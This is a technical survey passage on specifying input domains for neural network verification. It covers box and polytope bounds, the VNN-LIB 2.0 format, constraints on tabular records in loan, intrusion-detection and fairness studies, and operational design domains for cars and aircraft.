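Boxes suit the most successful verifiers because of how those tools compute bounds. In bound propagation, the verifier constructs a linear function w·x + c that never exceeds the network's output on D, and then finds its minimum over D. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, give the formula for a box with centre x̂ and half-widths ε:

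> minimum = w·x̂ − |w|·ε + c.

For each input, this picks whichever end of the interval makes the function smaller, so it needs no search. If the resulting bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, a procedure called branch and bound.

A union of boxes is also easy to handle, because a property holds on the union exactly when it holds on each box. Property 6 has two boxes, so it takes two verifier runs.

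Linear constraints take more computation because minimizing a linear function over a polytope requires solving a linear program, and this has to be done repeatedly. Verifiers based on the simplex method, such as Reluplex, can add such constraints directly. Other tools, including four in the 2026 competition, use star sets, which are linear images of polytopes and can therefore represent a polytope exactly. In *Out of the Shadows* (2025), verification took 823.3 seconds on average with exact bounds on a polytope and 1.0 second with approximate ones, and both versions verified every instance.

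Zhou and colleagues avoid the general linear program by attaching a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each constraint. The two-sensor network shows how this works. Let the box be the unit square and the constraint x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.1. Every input that meets the constraint also satisfies

> x₁ − x₂ ≤ (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1β ≤ |1 − β| + 0.1β.

The bound is 1 when β = 0, the same as without the constraint, and 0.1 when β = 1, which is exact. For a single constraint, the method always finds the best β by sorting a short list of candidates. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. This method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, while a commercial solver stopped after ten steps took 2.47 seconds and reached similar accuracy. The constraints in these experiments came mostly from the verifier's own search, but the method also accepts constraints from other sources.

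### The price of a surrounding box

A less demanding option, which Zhou and colleagues also offer, is to replace the constrained set with the smallest box around it. In property 3, the ownship's speed runs from 980 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder's from 960 to 1,200 ft/s. The combined limit of 2,100 ft/s lowers the maximum to 1,140 ft/s for the ownship and 1,120 ft/s for the intruder. The new box contains every encounter that meets the limit, so a proof over it is sound. But it also contains encounters that exceed the limit, by up to 160 ft/s when both aircraft fly at their maximum. The permitted speeds form a triangle that fills half of the speed rectangle, and any counterexample in the other half is off-domain.

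For the two sensors, the surrounding box doesn't help because it is still the full unit square, which contains the counterexample (1, 0). Splitting the square into 100 smaller squares with sides of 0.1 and keeping only the 28 that cover the valid strip makes the property N ≤ 0.2 provable, because the readings never differ by more than 0.2 in any of them. The true property N ≤ 0.1 still can't be proved this way, because any finite set of boxes that covers the strip extends past its diagonal edge. The number of boxes also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten intervals per input would give 100,000 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu.

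Sometimes a linear layer in front of the network solves the problem exactly. Let a, b and c each run from 0 to 1, and set

> x₁ = 0.1a + 0.9c, x₂ = 0.1b + 0.9c.

These pairs exactly fill the valid strip. Since x₁ − x₂ = 0.1(a − b), a verifier that accepts only boxes can now prove N ≤ 0.1. This works only for domains that are linear images of boxes, known as zonotopes, so it does not work for the triangle of permitted speeds, which is not a zonotope.

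Another workaround puts the constraint into an extra output. In SAT ReLU, a benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the declared domain allows every input to range from 0 to 1, but only the values 0 and 1 are valid. The networks have a second output that is positive if any input takes another value, and a counterexample must keep that output at or below zero. This limits the effective domain to the corners of the declared box.

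### VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

Most verifiers read properties in a text format called VNN-LIB. The network comes in a separate file, usually in ONNX format. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample by combining the precondition with the negation of the postcondition. The property holds if no input satisfies both.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) explains that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax and that verifiers ended up reading incompatible variants of it. Version 1.0 assumed one network with one input array and one output array. It could not relate two runs of a network, refer to values inside a network, or specify the type of arithmetic. To get around these limits, people merged several networks into one file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

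It is unclear whether version 1.0 allowed linear constraints. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express them, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as its predecessor. The old standard has no formal syntax, so consulting it can't settle the question.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version in December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. In version 2.0, the precondition of property 3 with the combined speed limit looks like this, after a line that gives the version number:

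```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] -0.3035312) (<= X[0] -0.2985528)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.0095493) (<= X[1] 0.0095493)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.4933803) (<= X[2] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[3] 0.3) (<= X[3] 0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[4] 0.3) (<= X[4] 0.5)))
(assert (<= (+ (* 1100.0 X[3]) (* 1200.0 X[4])) 850.0))
```

Indices start at zero, so X[3] and X[4] are the speeds. The decimals are rounded outwards so that D contains every encounter in the original box. The type "real" lets the verifier treat the network as an exact function of real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds. With a type such as "float32", the verifier's answer must hold for that particular computer arithmetic.

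Version 2.0 also allows several networks, several input arrays, and constraints on values inside a network. Two declarations can refer to the same network, so a precondition can cover pairs of inputs, such as two encounters that differ only in distance. The grammar allows products of inputs, so it can express the pendulum constraint cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. A verifier need not support all of these features, and the standard lets it report which ones it lacks.

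### Adoption in the 2026 competition

All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions of the format. Four of the six in the extended track came only in version 2.0. These four account for 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. Six of the 13 tools solved at least one of those 200 instances, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved instances in all four benchmarks.

Tools could fall back on the 1.0 file when they met an unfamiliar construct, so support for the new format is narrower than the 24 benchmarks suggest. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 next year.

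### Exact inputs for counterexamples

The 2026 rule requires a counterexample to satisfy the input constraints exactly, so D is the same for every tool. Under the earlier tolerance, two tools could give contradictory answers and both be counted correct, because a counterexample could lie slightly outside D. A tolerance isn't always negligible, since one of 10⁻⁴ on the normalized distance would amount to 6 ft. Property 4 fixes ψ at exactly 0, so any tolerance would give its flat box volume.

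The 2026 rules still allow a tolerance on outputs because of rounding. *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025) describes counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, and the organisers of the 2025 competition decided to report results both with and without a tolerance. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recomputed every output with one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but they acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary still depend on numerical details.

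Exact input checking makes equations awkward as domains. Computers store inputs as binary fractions, and the only binary fractions that satisfy a² + b² = 1 are pairs in which one number is 0 and the other is 1 or −1, so nearly every state of the pendulum would fail the check. A thin band, with a² + b² between 0.999 and 1.001, would be more practical, but it would admit some impossible states.

### Datasets and problem-level quantities

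Before VNN-LIB 2.0 appeared, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) criticised VNN-LIB in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, partly because a specification cannot refer to a dataset. People often approximate the valid inputs by small regions around the training examples, and the specification would have to spell out every region. For a network with 792 inputs, a one-line robustness formula around a single image already takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, and some training sets contain hundreds of millions of examples.

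Cordeiro and colleagues also object to what they call the embedding gap. Engineers think in distances, speeds and switch positions, while the verifier works only on vectors of numbers. An embedding function e converts these quantities into vectors, and normalization is a simple case of it. Most vectors don't correspond to any meaningful input. For example, if "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, the usual constraint 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 also admits 0.97. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore want the specification to include e, so that a compiler can produce the low-level query. A proof about the network would then have to carry over to the original quantities, and from there to the whole system.

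Version 2.0 fixes the syntax and much of the expressiveness, but its grammar still has no way to name a dataset or a physical unit. Tools that generate VNN-LIB queries have to supply these. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss Vehicle, a specification language that lets the user state the embedding, and CAISAR, a platform that can read a dataset and pass one specification to several verifiers. In CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, the user still types the normalized bounds by hand, beginning with 0.6 written out as a 64-bit number. The platform then handles the differences between verifiers. For property 1 on one network, Marabou timed out after ten minutes, while nnenum proved it from the same specification.

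Reading a dataset automatically would save thousands of lines, but it would not enlarge the regions around the examples. A better language therefore would not raise the low coverage that Geng and colleagues measured for such regions, which results from the choice of domain.

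## Rules that valid records obey in tabular and structured data

Even with a specification language, people need to know which rules valid inputs obey. Nobody knows these rules for photographs, but people know many of them for tabular data. Each input is a record with named columns, such as a loan application, a summary of a network connection or a patient's file, and the columns constrain each other. For example, the host name in a web address can't be longer than the whole address, and a loan's monthly instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term. A box lets every column vary independently, so it contains many records that break such rules.

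### Kinds of rules and their encodings

In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021), Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed the rules in earlier work and designed a small language for them. Each rule compares two arithmetic expressions or requires a value to come from a list. Rules can be combined using AND and OR. For loan applications to Lending Club, they identified 94 bounds, 19 columns that an applicant cannot change, and 10 relations between columns, seven of them nonlinear. For CTU-13, a collection of legitimate and botnet traffic from a university network, they identified 360 relations, 326 of them linear.

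| Rule | Example | Mixed-integer encoding | Effect of using a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 to 100 working hours a week | 1 ≤ x ≤ 100 | exact |
| Whole number | number of functions a program imports | x is an integer | admits fractions |
| Category | protocol is TCP, UDP or ICMP | a + b + c = 1, each 0 or 1 | admits several categories at once, or none |
| Fixed attribute | the applicant's age | x = x₀ | exact |
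| Linear relation | host name no longer than the address | h ≤ w | ignores the relation |
| Implication | UDP traffic (u = 1) has no TCP flag (f = 0) | f ≤ 1 − u, each 0 or 1 | ignores the implication |
| Computed column | instalment I for a loan of L | I = gL, if rate and term are fixed | lets I and L vary separately |

A mixed-integer linear program is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. ReLU networks can also be written in this form, using a zero-or-one variable for each unit, so one solver can handle the rules and the network together. SMT solvers, such as Reluplex, combine logic with arithmetic. They accept "and", "or" and "if" directly and search through the cases.

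Bound propagation on a box uses only the two ends of each interval. The verifier can easily improve on this for whole numbers by rounding the ends inwards and, when it splits the problem, separating "at most 2" from "at least 3" to exclude the values in between, but relations between columns are harder to handle.

The instalment on a loan of L at a monthly rate R over T months is

> I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

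For 10,000 dollars at 1% a month over 36 months, this gives 332.14 dollars. Suppose the applicant may change the amount by 10% either way. The smallest box that covers the outcomes runs from 9,000 to 11,000 dollars for the amount and from 298.93 to 365.36 for the instalment. It contains a loan of 11,000 with an instalment of 298.93, which no lender's software would produce. But with the rate and the term fixed, the formula reduces to I = 0.0332143 L. A linear layer in front of the network can compute I from L, and the problem has one input fewer. (Real records round the instalment to the cent, so a strict equation would exclude nearly all of them. The rule needs a margin of half a cent.)

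If the rate varies as well, the relation is curved, and a linear program can only enclose it. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a paper on networks that choose settings for an electricity grid, uses a mixed-integer linear program to find the worst violation of a grid limit over a bounded set of inputs. Adding the curved, nonlinear relations of the grid's physics often turns this into a mixed-integer quadratic program that nobody can solve in reasonable time.

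Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, verified networks that estimate voltages in a standard 24-bus test grid. Their input regions let the active and reactive power at the nodes vary around given cases, by up to 10⁻⁵ in the smallest regions and 10⁻² in the largest, with no equation relating the values. In a working grid, generation has to equal demand plus losses. Unless one generator can adjust its output to restore this balance, nearly every point in such a region is physically impossible, although the imbalance hardly matters at 10⁻⁵.

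### Rules about records and rules about changes

Unlike the other rules in the table, the fixed attribute limits how a record may change. Ages of 30 and 60 are both valid, but an applicant's age can't be changed from 30 to 60 to get a loan. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) uses the term "domain constraints" for rules about which records are valid, such as the requirement that network packets obey the TCP/IP protocol, and separates them from constraints on the adversary.

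The valid input set V depends only on rules about records. Rules about changes define a second set for each record x, containing the records that a person or an attacker could turn x into. In a property about evasion, the altered record must belong to both sets. A property about all applicants uses only V, because holding age fixed would restrict the proof to people the same age as the one in the example.

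Changing one value in a record can also change others that the person making the change does not control. When an applicant asks for a larger loan, the lender's system computes a larger instalment. In the credit system that *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses as an illustration, an attacker may not even know which columns the lender adds.

For malware, the natural rule is that a changed program must still work. The malware benchmark in *NNV3* covers changes such as appending harmless bytes or editing sections that never run. Limits on an attacker can also be one-sided. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models*, assumed that attackers control only their own packets, and can delay them, pad them or set extra flags, but cannot make them smaller or faster. In a search for evasions of a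 database-attack detector, delays were by far the most effective of the three changes, and extra flags alone never evaded the detector.

### The eight corners of a three-way category

Networks usually receive a category in one-hot coding, which has one input for each possible value, set to 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the rest. A category with three possible values becomes three inputs. If each input can range from 0 to 1, the allowed inputs form a box with eight corners, and only (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are valid.

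Suppose the score is S = 2a + 2b + 2c and the requirement is that S be at most 3. On the box, S has a maximum of 6, at (1, 1, 1), so the verifier reports a violation. This is a false alarm because a record cannot have all three categories at once. Each of the three valid records gives S = 2, which meets the requirement.

The equation a + b + c = 1 removes the false alarm without any integer variables. It restricts the box to a triangle whose corners are the three valid records, and S equals 2 everywhere on that triangle. For any linear score, the maximum over the triangle is the largest of the three weights, while the maximum over the box is the sum of the positive weights. The gap therefore grows with the number of categories. With 50 occupations and a weight of 2 for each, the maximum is 100 over the box and 2 over the valid records.

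The triangle is not always enough. The function

> T = a − ReLU(a − b)

equals the smaller of a and b, which is 0 for every valid record. But at (0.5, 0.5, 0), halfway between two categories, T is 0.5. A verifier that knows only the triangle can refute the true property T ≤ 0.25. It has to treat a, b and c as integers or check the three categories one at a time. A VNN-LIB query can list them as three boxes without volume.

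Bound propagation can use the triangle directly. *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) derives the tightest possible linear bounds for a single ReLU unit on a simplex, the generalization of this triangle to any number of categories. The upper bound interpolates between the unit's values at the corners. The paper's simplex requires the inputs to add up to at most 1, so it also contains (0, 0, 0), a record with no category. Including this point doesn't change whether "S is at most 3" holds, but it would make "S is at least 1" fail even though every valid record satisfies it.

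The method was tested on a network that recognises a dish from a photograph and a recipe. The text enters as word frequencies, which are non-negative and add up to 1, and the property covered every possible recipe text. Fractions are valid here, so the simplex describes the valid inputs much better than it does for a category. In the same computing time, the verifier proved the property for 42.2% of 2,164 test images, up from 17.9% with a comparison method that used the same simplex as its input domain but lacked the new upper bounds inside the network. A rule in the precondition can therefore lose much of its effect in later layers.

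### Implications and the number of cases

In one collection of network traffic, a connection that the other side rejects transfers zero bytes. With r = 1 for a rejected connection, the mixed-integer form is

> bytes ≤ M(1 − r),

where M is at least as large as any valid byte count. If M is too small, the inequality cuts off real connections. If it is far too large, it becomes nearly useless to a solver that temporarily lets r take fractions, because r = 0.5 then allows M/2 bytes. An SMT solver takes the implication as it stands. A verifier for boxes can split it into two: r = 1 with zero bytes, and r = 0 with any number.

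Such splits multiply the number of checks. Flood and colleagues' detector reads the first ten packets of a connection, each of which goes either in or out, so a property that covers every combination of directions takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks. They kept four common combinations, which reduced the number of checks to 16 but covered only about 60% of the malicious training data. The omitted combinations are also possible, so the reduced property leaves some valid inputs unchecked.

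Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 framework could be adapted to avoid listing the cases. It translates every rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys the rule. For p ≤ q the penalty is max(0, p − q), "and" adds two penalties, and "or" takes the smaller one. They built these penalties for attacks, but a ReLU network can compute each step for linear rules, since the smaller of p and q is p − ReLU(p − q). One could attach the total penalty to the network as an extra output and accept only counterexamples that keep it at zero, much as the SAT ReLU benchmark does. This would shorten the specification, but it might not speed up verification, because the verifier would still have to work through the cases internally.

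### Where the rules come from

The easiest source of rules is the database schema, which lists column types, permitted categories and sometimes ranges. Column definitions supply more, for example that one column is the sum of others. Documented rules are less common than one might expect. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy searched for datasets to include in *TabularBench* and found only five that were public and real-world, had a binary classification task, and had relations between columns that were stated or could be inferred from the definitions.

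Protocol standards are stricter, but they apply to packets, while many intrusion detectors receive statistics about whole connections. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*, describe this disconnect between traffic and features as difficult to bridge. For their verified detector, the same group used the size, direction, timing and flags of individual packets instead of columns such as the mean packet size, partly so that the rules would be easy to write.

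Experts rarely get all the rules right at the first attempt, so Flood and colleagues used the verifier to find the gaps. If it returned a connection with an impossible packet size or a negative duration, they added a rule and ran the verifier again. Some specifications took more than 40 rounds. The method is practical, but it shrinks D until the proof succeeds. If the expert mistakes an unusual but real connection for an impossible one, the new rule excludes it from D and hides a genuine fault in the network.

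The remaining source of rules is the data. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) includes a procedure for learning rules that nobody has specified. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) uses Valiant's algorithm from learning theory, which starts with every rule of a given form and deletes any rule that a record breaks.

Suppose a table has two columns, the protocol (TCP or UDP) and the service (SSH, DNS or NTP), and four records: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. The algorithm keeps the rules that SSH uses only TCP and NTP uses only UDP. Without the record of DNS over TCP, it would also keep the rule that DNS uses only UDP, which is false because DNS uses TCP for some exchanges. Similarly, for the two temperature sensors, mining logs in which the first sensor always read low would produce x₁ ≤ x₂, the rule that hid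 half of the valid inputs.

### When a mined rule is false

Valiant's algorithm never deletes a true rule, so if the initial list is rich enough, the surviving rules admit only valid records (D ⊆ V), though they may exclude many valid ones. Sheatsley and colleagues prove that with the richest list, D shrinks to the training records, so a proof over D would amount to a test on the training data. They chose the simplest form of rule instead, which excludes the fewest records.

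They then checked how well such rules hold up on new data. They used NSL-KDD, a collection of network traffic with attacks, reduced to 11 columns, and a dataset of features of phishing and legitimate websites, reduced to 10. Mining only the training records produced 5,874 rules for NSL-KDD and 2,143 for the website data. Of the real records held back for testing, 1.7% in NSL-KDD and 0.45% in the website data broke at least one rule. Mining the full datasets produced 5,330 and 1,995 rules, so 544 and 148 of the original rules apparently failed on the held-back records.

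Sheatsley and colleagues read the low rejection rates as evidence that the rules generalise well, which is fair for their purpose of describing which attacks are realistic. But a proof that assumes these rules does not cover the 1.7% of records that the rules reject. Those records are also unlikely to be a random sample, because a rule fails on combinations that the training data lacked, and a network is most likely to go wrong on such inputs.

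Some mined rules describe habits that can change. In the traffic data, connections that failed during the opening handshake with a particular service went to many different destinations. This pattern came almost entirely from probing attacks, in which someone tries one machine after another. The protocol doesn't require the pattern, and an attacker can stop producing it. Rules can also become outdated, for instance when a service drops a protocol. Outdated rules are deleted automatically when new records violate them, but restoring a rule that old records deleted requires a log of the deletions or starting over.

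When a property applies to inputs that break a rule, an error in the rule can force the network to misclassify valid inputs. Flood and colleagues define a valid TCP handshake partly by packet sizes of 52, 52 and 40 bytes. One of their properties requires the verdict "malicious" for any input that breaks this rule or a similar one for web connections. But TCP headers can carry optional fields, so a legitimate client may open with a 60-byte packet. A property that assumes the rule would leave this client out of the proof, whereas any network proven to satisfy the "malicious" property will flag the client as an attack.

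### Attacks with and without the rules

An adversarial attack alters an input until the network misclassifies it, so a successful attack is a counterexample. Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 experiments show how much the rules matter. They tried to get 4,000 rejected loan applications accepted and 389 botnet records classified as legitimate. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, changes an input step by step to increase the network's error. It succeeded on all 389 botnet records and 22.20% of the loan applications, but none of the altered records obeyed the rules.

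Every one of these counterexamples was therefore off-domain, but the networks were still unsafe in practice. A genetic search that also minimized rule violations found valid altered records that fooled the loan network in 97.48% of cases and the traffic network in all of them. Repairing PGD's records with a solver never worked, because either the repaired record no longer fooled the network or the solver found no valid record close enough.

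Sheatsley and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their mined rules. Up to 82% of the records that PGD produced broke the rules. The researchers then used a logic solver to change a few columns of each record until it obeyed the rules, and measured the network's accuracy again. On the phishing data, accuracy recovered by up to 34%. The solver could not repair about 40% of the PGD records in that data, and the researchers counted those as correctly classified. This is justified only if the deployed system checks the rules before it accepts the network's answer. An attack designed to change few columns did better, and the solver could repair nearly all of its records.

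*TabularBench* extended the comparison to more than 200 networks. Accuracy on unaltered data did not reliably predict accuracy under attack. Two loan networks with ordinary training classified 69.5% and 66.4% of unaltered records correctly, but only 7.9% and 53.6% under attacks that respected the rules. All the malware networks stayed above 90% under such attacks. Among networks with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to attacks that ignore the rules and robustness to attacks that respect them. They warn that ignoring the rules overestimates robustness and leads people to choose the wrong network.

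If a verifier ignores the rules, its input domain is too wide, and it can fail to prove properties that hold for all valid records. An attack that ignores them can err in the opposite direction. Unlike a proof, an attack can miss counterexamples, and if it mostly searches impossible records, it may overlook valid counterexamples nearby.

### A verified intrusion detector

Flood and colleagues used hand-written rules in proofs about a malicious-traffic detector with about 44,000 parameters. They wrote the properties in Vehicle and checked them with Marabou, an SMT-based verifier. One property, for ordinary web traffic, requires the verdict "benign" if the handshake, web connection, timing and packet sizes are all valid. Others require the verdict "malicious" for particular kinds of attack. Checking all the properties took roughly eight minutes.

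In a first trial, with a detector of simple network scans, the verifier could prove nothing until violations found inside the specified regions were added to the training data. For the detector of denial-of-service attacks, this change also raised the F1 score on traffic from another year from 0.56 to 0.91. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines missed attacks and false alarms. Training for robustness in small balls around the data gave only 0.58, even though the verifier could prove that robustness. A plausible reason is that the balls ignore the structure of traffic and stay close to the old data, whereas the regions defined by the rules extend to where new traffic may fall.

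They also measured how much recorded traffic satisfied the preconditions, which few papers do:

| Traffic | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service, all attack rules | 99.92% | 100.00% |
| Denial of service, verified rules | 65.61% | 82.83% |
| Benign, same detector | 7.11% | 2.22% |

The verified attack rules cover far more than balls around known examples usually do. The benign figures are low because the rules describe only one type of benign traffic, so Flood and colleagues consider them encouraging. But most traffic on a typical network is benign, and its false-alarm rate must still be assessed almost entirely by testing rather than proof.

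Verifying larger networks is possible but slow. The property for ordinary web traffic held for all eight network sizes tested. The largest had 2.8 million parameters, and its proof took about five and a half hours instead of 41 seconds.

### Pairs of people in fairness properties

Individual fairness requires a network to treat two people alike if they differ only in a protected attribute such as race, sex or age, so its precondition describes pairs of records. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), a verifier based on an SMT solver, uses a precondition with three parts: every column lies within its bounds, the unprotected columns are equal, and the protected attribute differs. The bounds come from the training data, for example 1 to 100 working hours a week. A user can narrow the domain, say to people in sales with at least a high-school education, or allow a small difference in an unprotected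 column.

This precondition does not relate the columns of one record to each other. The Adult Census data, which networks use to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, include a family relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife". Changing only the sex of a male husband gives a female husband, a combination that hardly ever occurs in the data. The property also never compares a husband with a wife, because their relationship columns differ, even though many people would want that comparison. A rule that ties sex to relationship would exclude the unlikely pairs. Adding the missing pairs requires deciding what else should change along with a person's sex, which no rule about valid records can determine.

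Biswas and Rajan tested 25 networks for income, credit risk and bank marketing. Within 30 minutes per network, Fairify reached a verdict on 19 and found violations in all of them. The solver alone reached a verdict on only one, with a limit of 30 hours. For one credit network, Fairify divided the domain into 201 parts, proved fairness in 199 and found unfair pairs in the other two (one of these results applies to a slightly pruned network). That network would treat two real applicants unfairly only if they matched an unfair pair in one of those two parts.

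*Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) states that its proofs require an exact encoding of the input constraints and an exhaustive search. Such a proof would still hold if the domain were too wide, but some of the pairs the tool returns as evidence of unfairness could then be impossible.

Tumlin and colleagues verified two income networks on regions around individual records from the same census data. When only the sensitive attribute could change, they certified 89% and 87% of the records. When the other columns could vary as well, the shares fell to 69% and 71% at a radius of 0.05, and to 22% and 27% at 0.10. If ages from 17 to 90 are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 is about seven years, which is a sensible difference to allow. For a yes-or-no column coded as 0 or 1, the only valid value within that radius is the one the record already has.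 If the radius applies to such columns too, some records may have lost certification because of invalid inputs, such as a value of 0.1 in a column for whether someone is married.

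## Operational design domains and the inputs they imply

Rules such as those for loan applications describe single records, but for cars and aircraft, engineers usually start with the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, such as roads, weather and speeds. These conditions are the system's operational design domain (ODD). If a network takes those same quantities as inputs, the ODD can serve directly as the claimed domain D. A network that takes camera images needs an extra step, because "light rain" does not specify any pixel values.

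### Definitions for roads and aircraft

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, a standard on driving automation. An ODD consists of the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography, time of day and traffic. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that the standard defines neither "operating condition" nor "restriction". The standard also does not relate the ODD to any larger set.

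Shakeri starts from that larger set, the operational domain (OD), which describes the surroundings in which vehicles drive. If n attributes describe the surroundings and attribute i takes values in a set Tᵢ, then, leaving aside time and place,

> OD = T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ
>
> ODD = {c ∈ OD : c satisfies the specification}.

A specification uses "and" and "not" to combine statements, each of which compares one attribute with a constant. Shakeri's example is a system for motorways without pedestrians, at speeds up to 60 km/h:

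> road type = motorway, and pedestrian present = false, and speed < 60 km/h.

Even this short translation changes the boundary, because the English version allows exactly 60 km/h and the formula does not. The specification also leaves out the weather. For such gaps, Shakeri suggests the permissive assumption, under which the system accepts every value of an omitted attribute. The example then includes fog, snow and darkness, so a proof for the whole ODD has to cover them.

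A list of ranges, like a box, treats the attributes as independent, but many practical limits relate one attribute to another. For example, a car should be able to see at least as far as its braking distance, which is v²/(2a) at speed v and deceleration a. For a = 5 m/s², this distance is 7 m at 30 km/h and 28 m at 60 km/h. Shakeri's statements can only approximate this limit, by splitting it into many small cases.

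An ODD also differs from the conditions that a vehicle actually meets. Shakeri uses the term "current operational domain" for the attribute values at the vehicle's present time and place. The ODD determines the intended use, and the valid input set V contains the inputs that can arise in that use. But a pedestrian can walk onto a motorway, and the network will then receive an input from outside its ODD.

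*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) defines the ODD differently, as a set of pairs (u, c), where c is a context and u is the utility the system provides in it. A pair belongs to the ODD if it satisfies the requirements, constraints and context for which developers built the system. On this definition every system has an ODD, even if nobody has written it down. Weyns and Andersson note that the ODD of a system with learned parts can be hard to determine in advance.

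This definition is unsuitable for a precondition. If the ODD contains only conditions in which the system meets its requirements, then it is true by definition that the system meets them throughout its ODD. A proof is informative only if its precondition comes from the intended use rather than the system's performance.

### From the aircraft to the model

Aviation engineers already specify operating conditions for a whole aircraft and pass parts of them down to its subsystems. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, extend this practice to machine learning. They use OD for the conditions of the whole product and ODD for the share that each layer of the design receives. Their example is a model used during takeoff:

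1. **Aircraft.** Engineers list parameters of the environment (such as temperature and wind), of operation (such as altitude and speed) and of system health (such as whether the system must keep working after a sensor fails). The example keeps only altitude and Mach number, which is airspeed divided by the speed of sound. The permitted combinations, known as the flight envelope, form an irregular hexagon.
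2. **Subsystem.** The subsystem that uses machine learning works only during takeoff, so it receives the low, slow part of the hexagon.
3. **Machine learning constituent.** This unit comprises one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. Its ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 ft.
4. **Model.** There are too few data on takeoffs below sea level, so the model's ODD starts at 0 ft.

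The constituent must still handle a takeoff from an airport below sea level by detecting that the altitude is outside the model's ODD and switching to another function. A proof about the model therefore covers only part of what the constituent has to do.

Engineers can also make the model's ODD larger than the aircraft's OD to gain some robustness. More often, experience in service shows that the ODD is too small. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and the ODD should extend to about Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues call the two versions of the ODD "as-specified" and "as-operated". A proof up to Mach 0.4 remains true in both cases, but if the designers missed a requirement, it doesn't cover some takeoffs that the model must handle.

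### An ODD that can serve as D

The takeoff model receives the Mach number and the altitude, so its ODD is a set of network inputs. Kaakai and colleagues draw this set as a pentagon because a box formed from the two ranges would have a corner where the aircraft stands still at 15,000 ft, and no runway is that high.

They do not give an equation for the edge that cuts off the corner. Suppose that it runs from Mach 0 at 14,500 ft to Mach 0.2 at 15,000 ft, and that the network's inputs are x₁ = Mach/0.4 and x₂ = altitude/15,000. Then D is

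> 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, 30x₂ ≤ 29 + 2x₁.

A verifier that supports linear constraints can use exactly this set, which leaves out less than 1% of the box.

Kaakai and colleagues classify the data that such a model may meet. The examples in this table are theirs:

| Category | Meaning | Example for the takeoff model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
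| Feasible corner case | at a corner of the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | limits that cannot occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | outside the ODD, but moved inside by a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, processed as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | inside the stated ranges, but only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, treated as Mach 0.225 because the ODD ignores air temperature |

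Whether an input is nominal or an edge case depends on the layer. For example, Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is an edge case for the model but nominal for the constituent, whose operational design domain (ODD) extends below sea level.

Testers need separate data for nominal points, edge cases and feasible corner cases, whereas a proof over the domain D covers all three. But the proof does not protect against inliers, which are erroneous inputs that still lie inside D. If a scaling error turns 20,000 ft into 2,000 ft, the proof covers the erroneous input, and the model's output may be right for 2,000 ft but wrong for the true value. Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing the input with one from an independent source.

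Novelty causes a similar failure without any data error. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number. If the correct output also depends on temperature, no function of Mach number and altitude alone can be right on both cold and warm days. A monitor may not catch this, because engineers who knew to measure temperature would already have made it a parameter. Kaakai and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a thorough search for parameters during development.

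### Conditions and pixels

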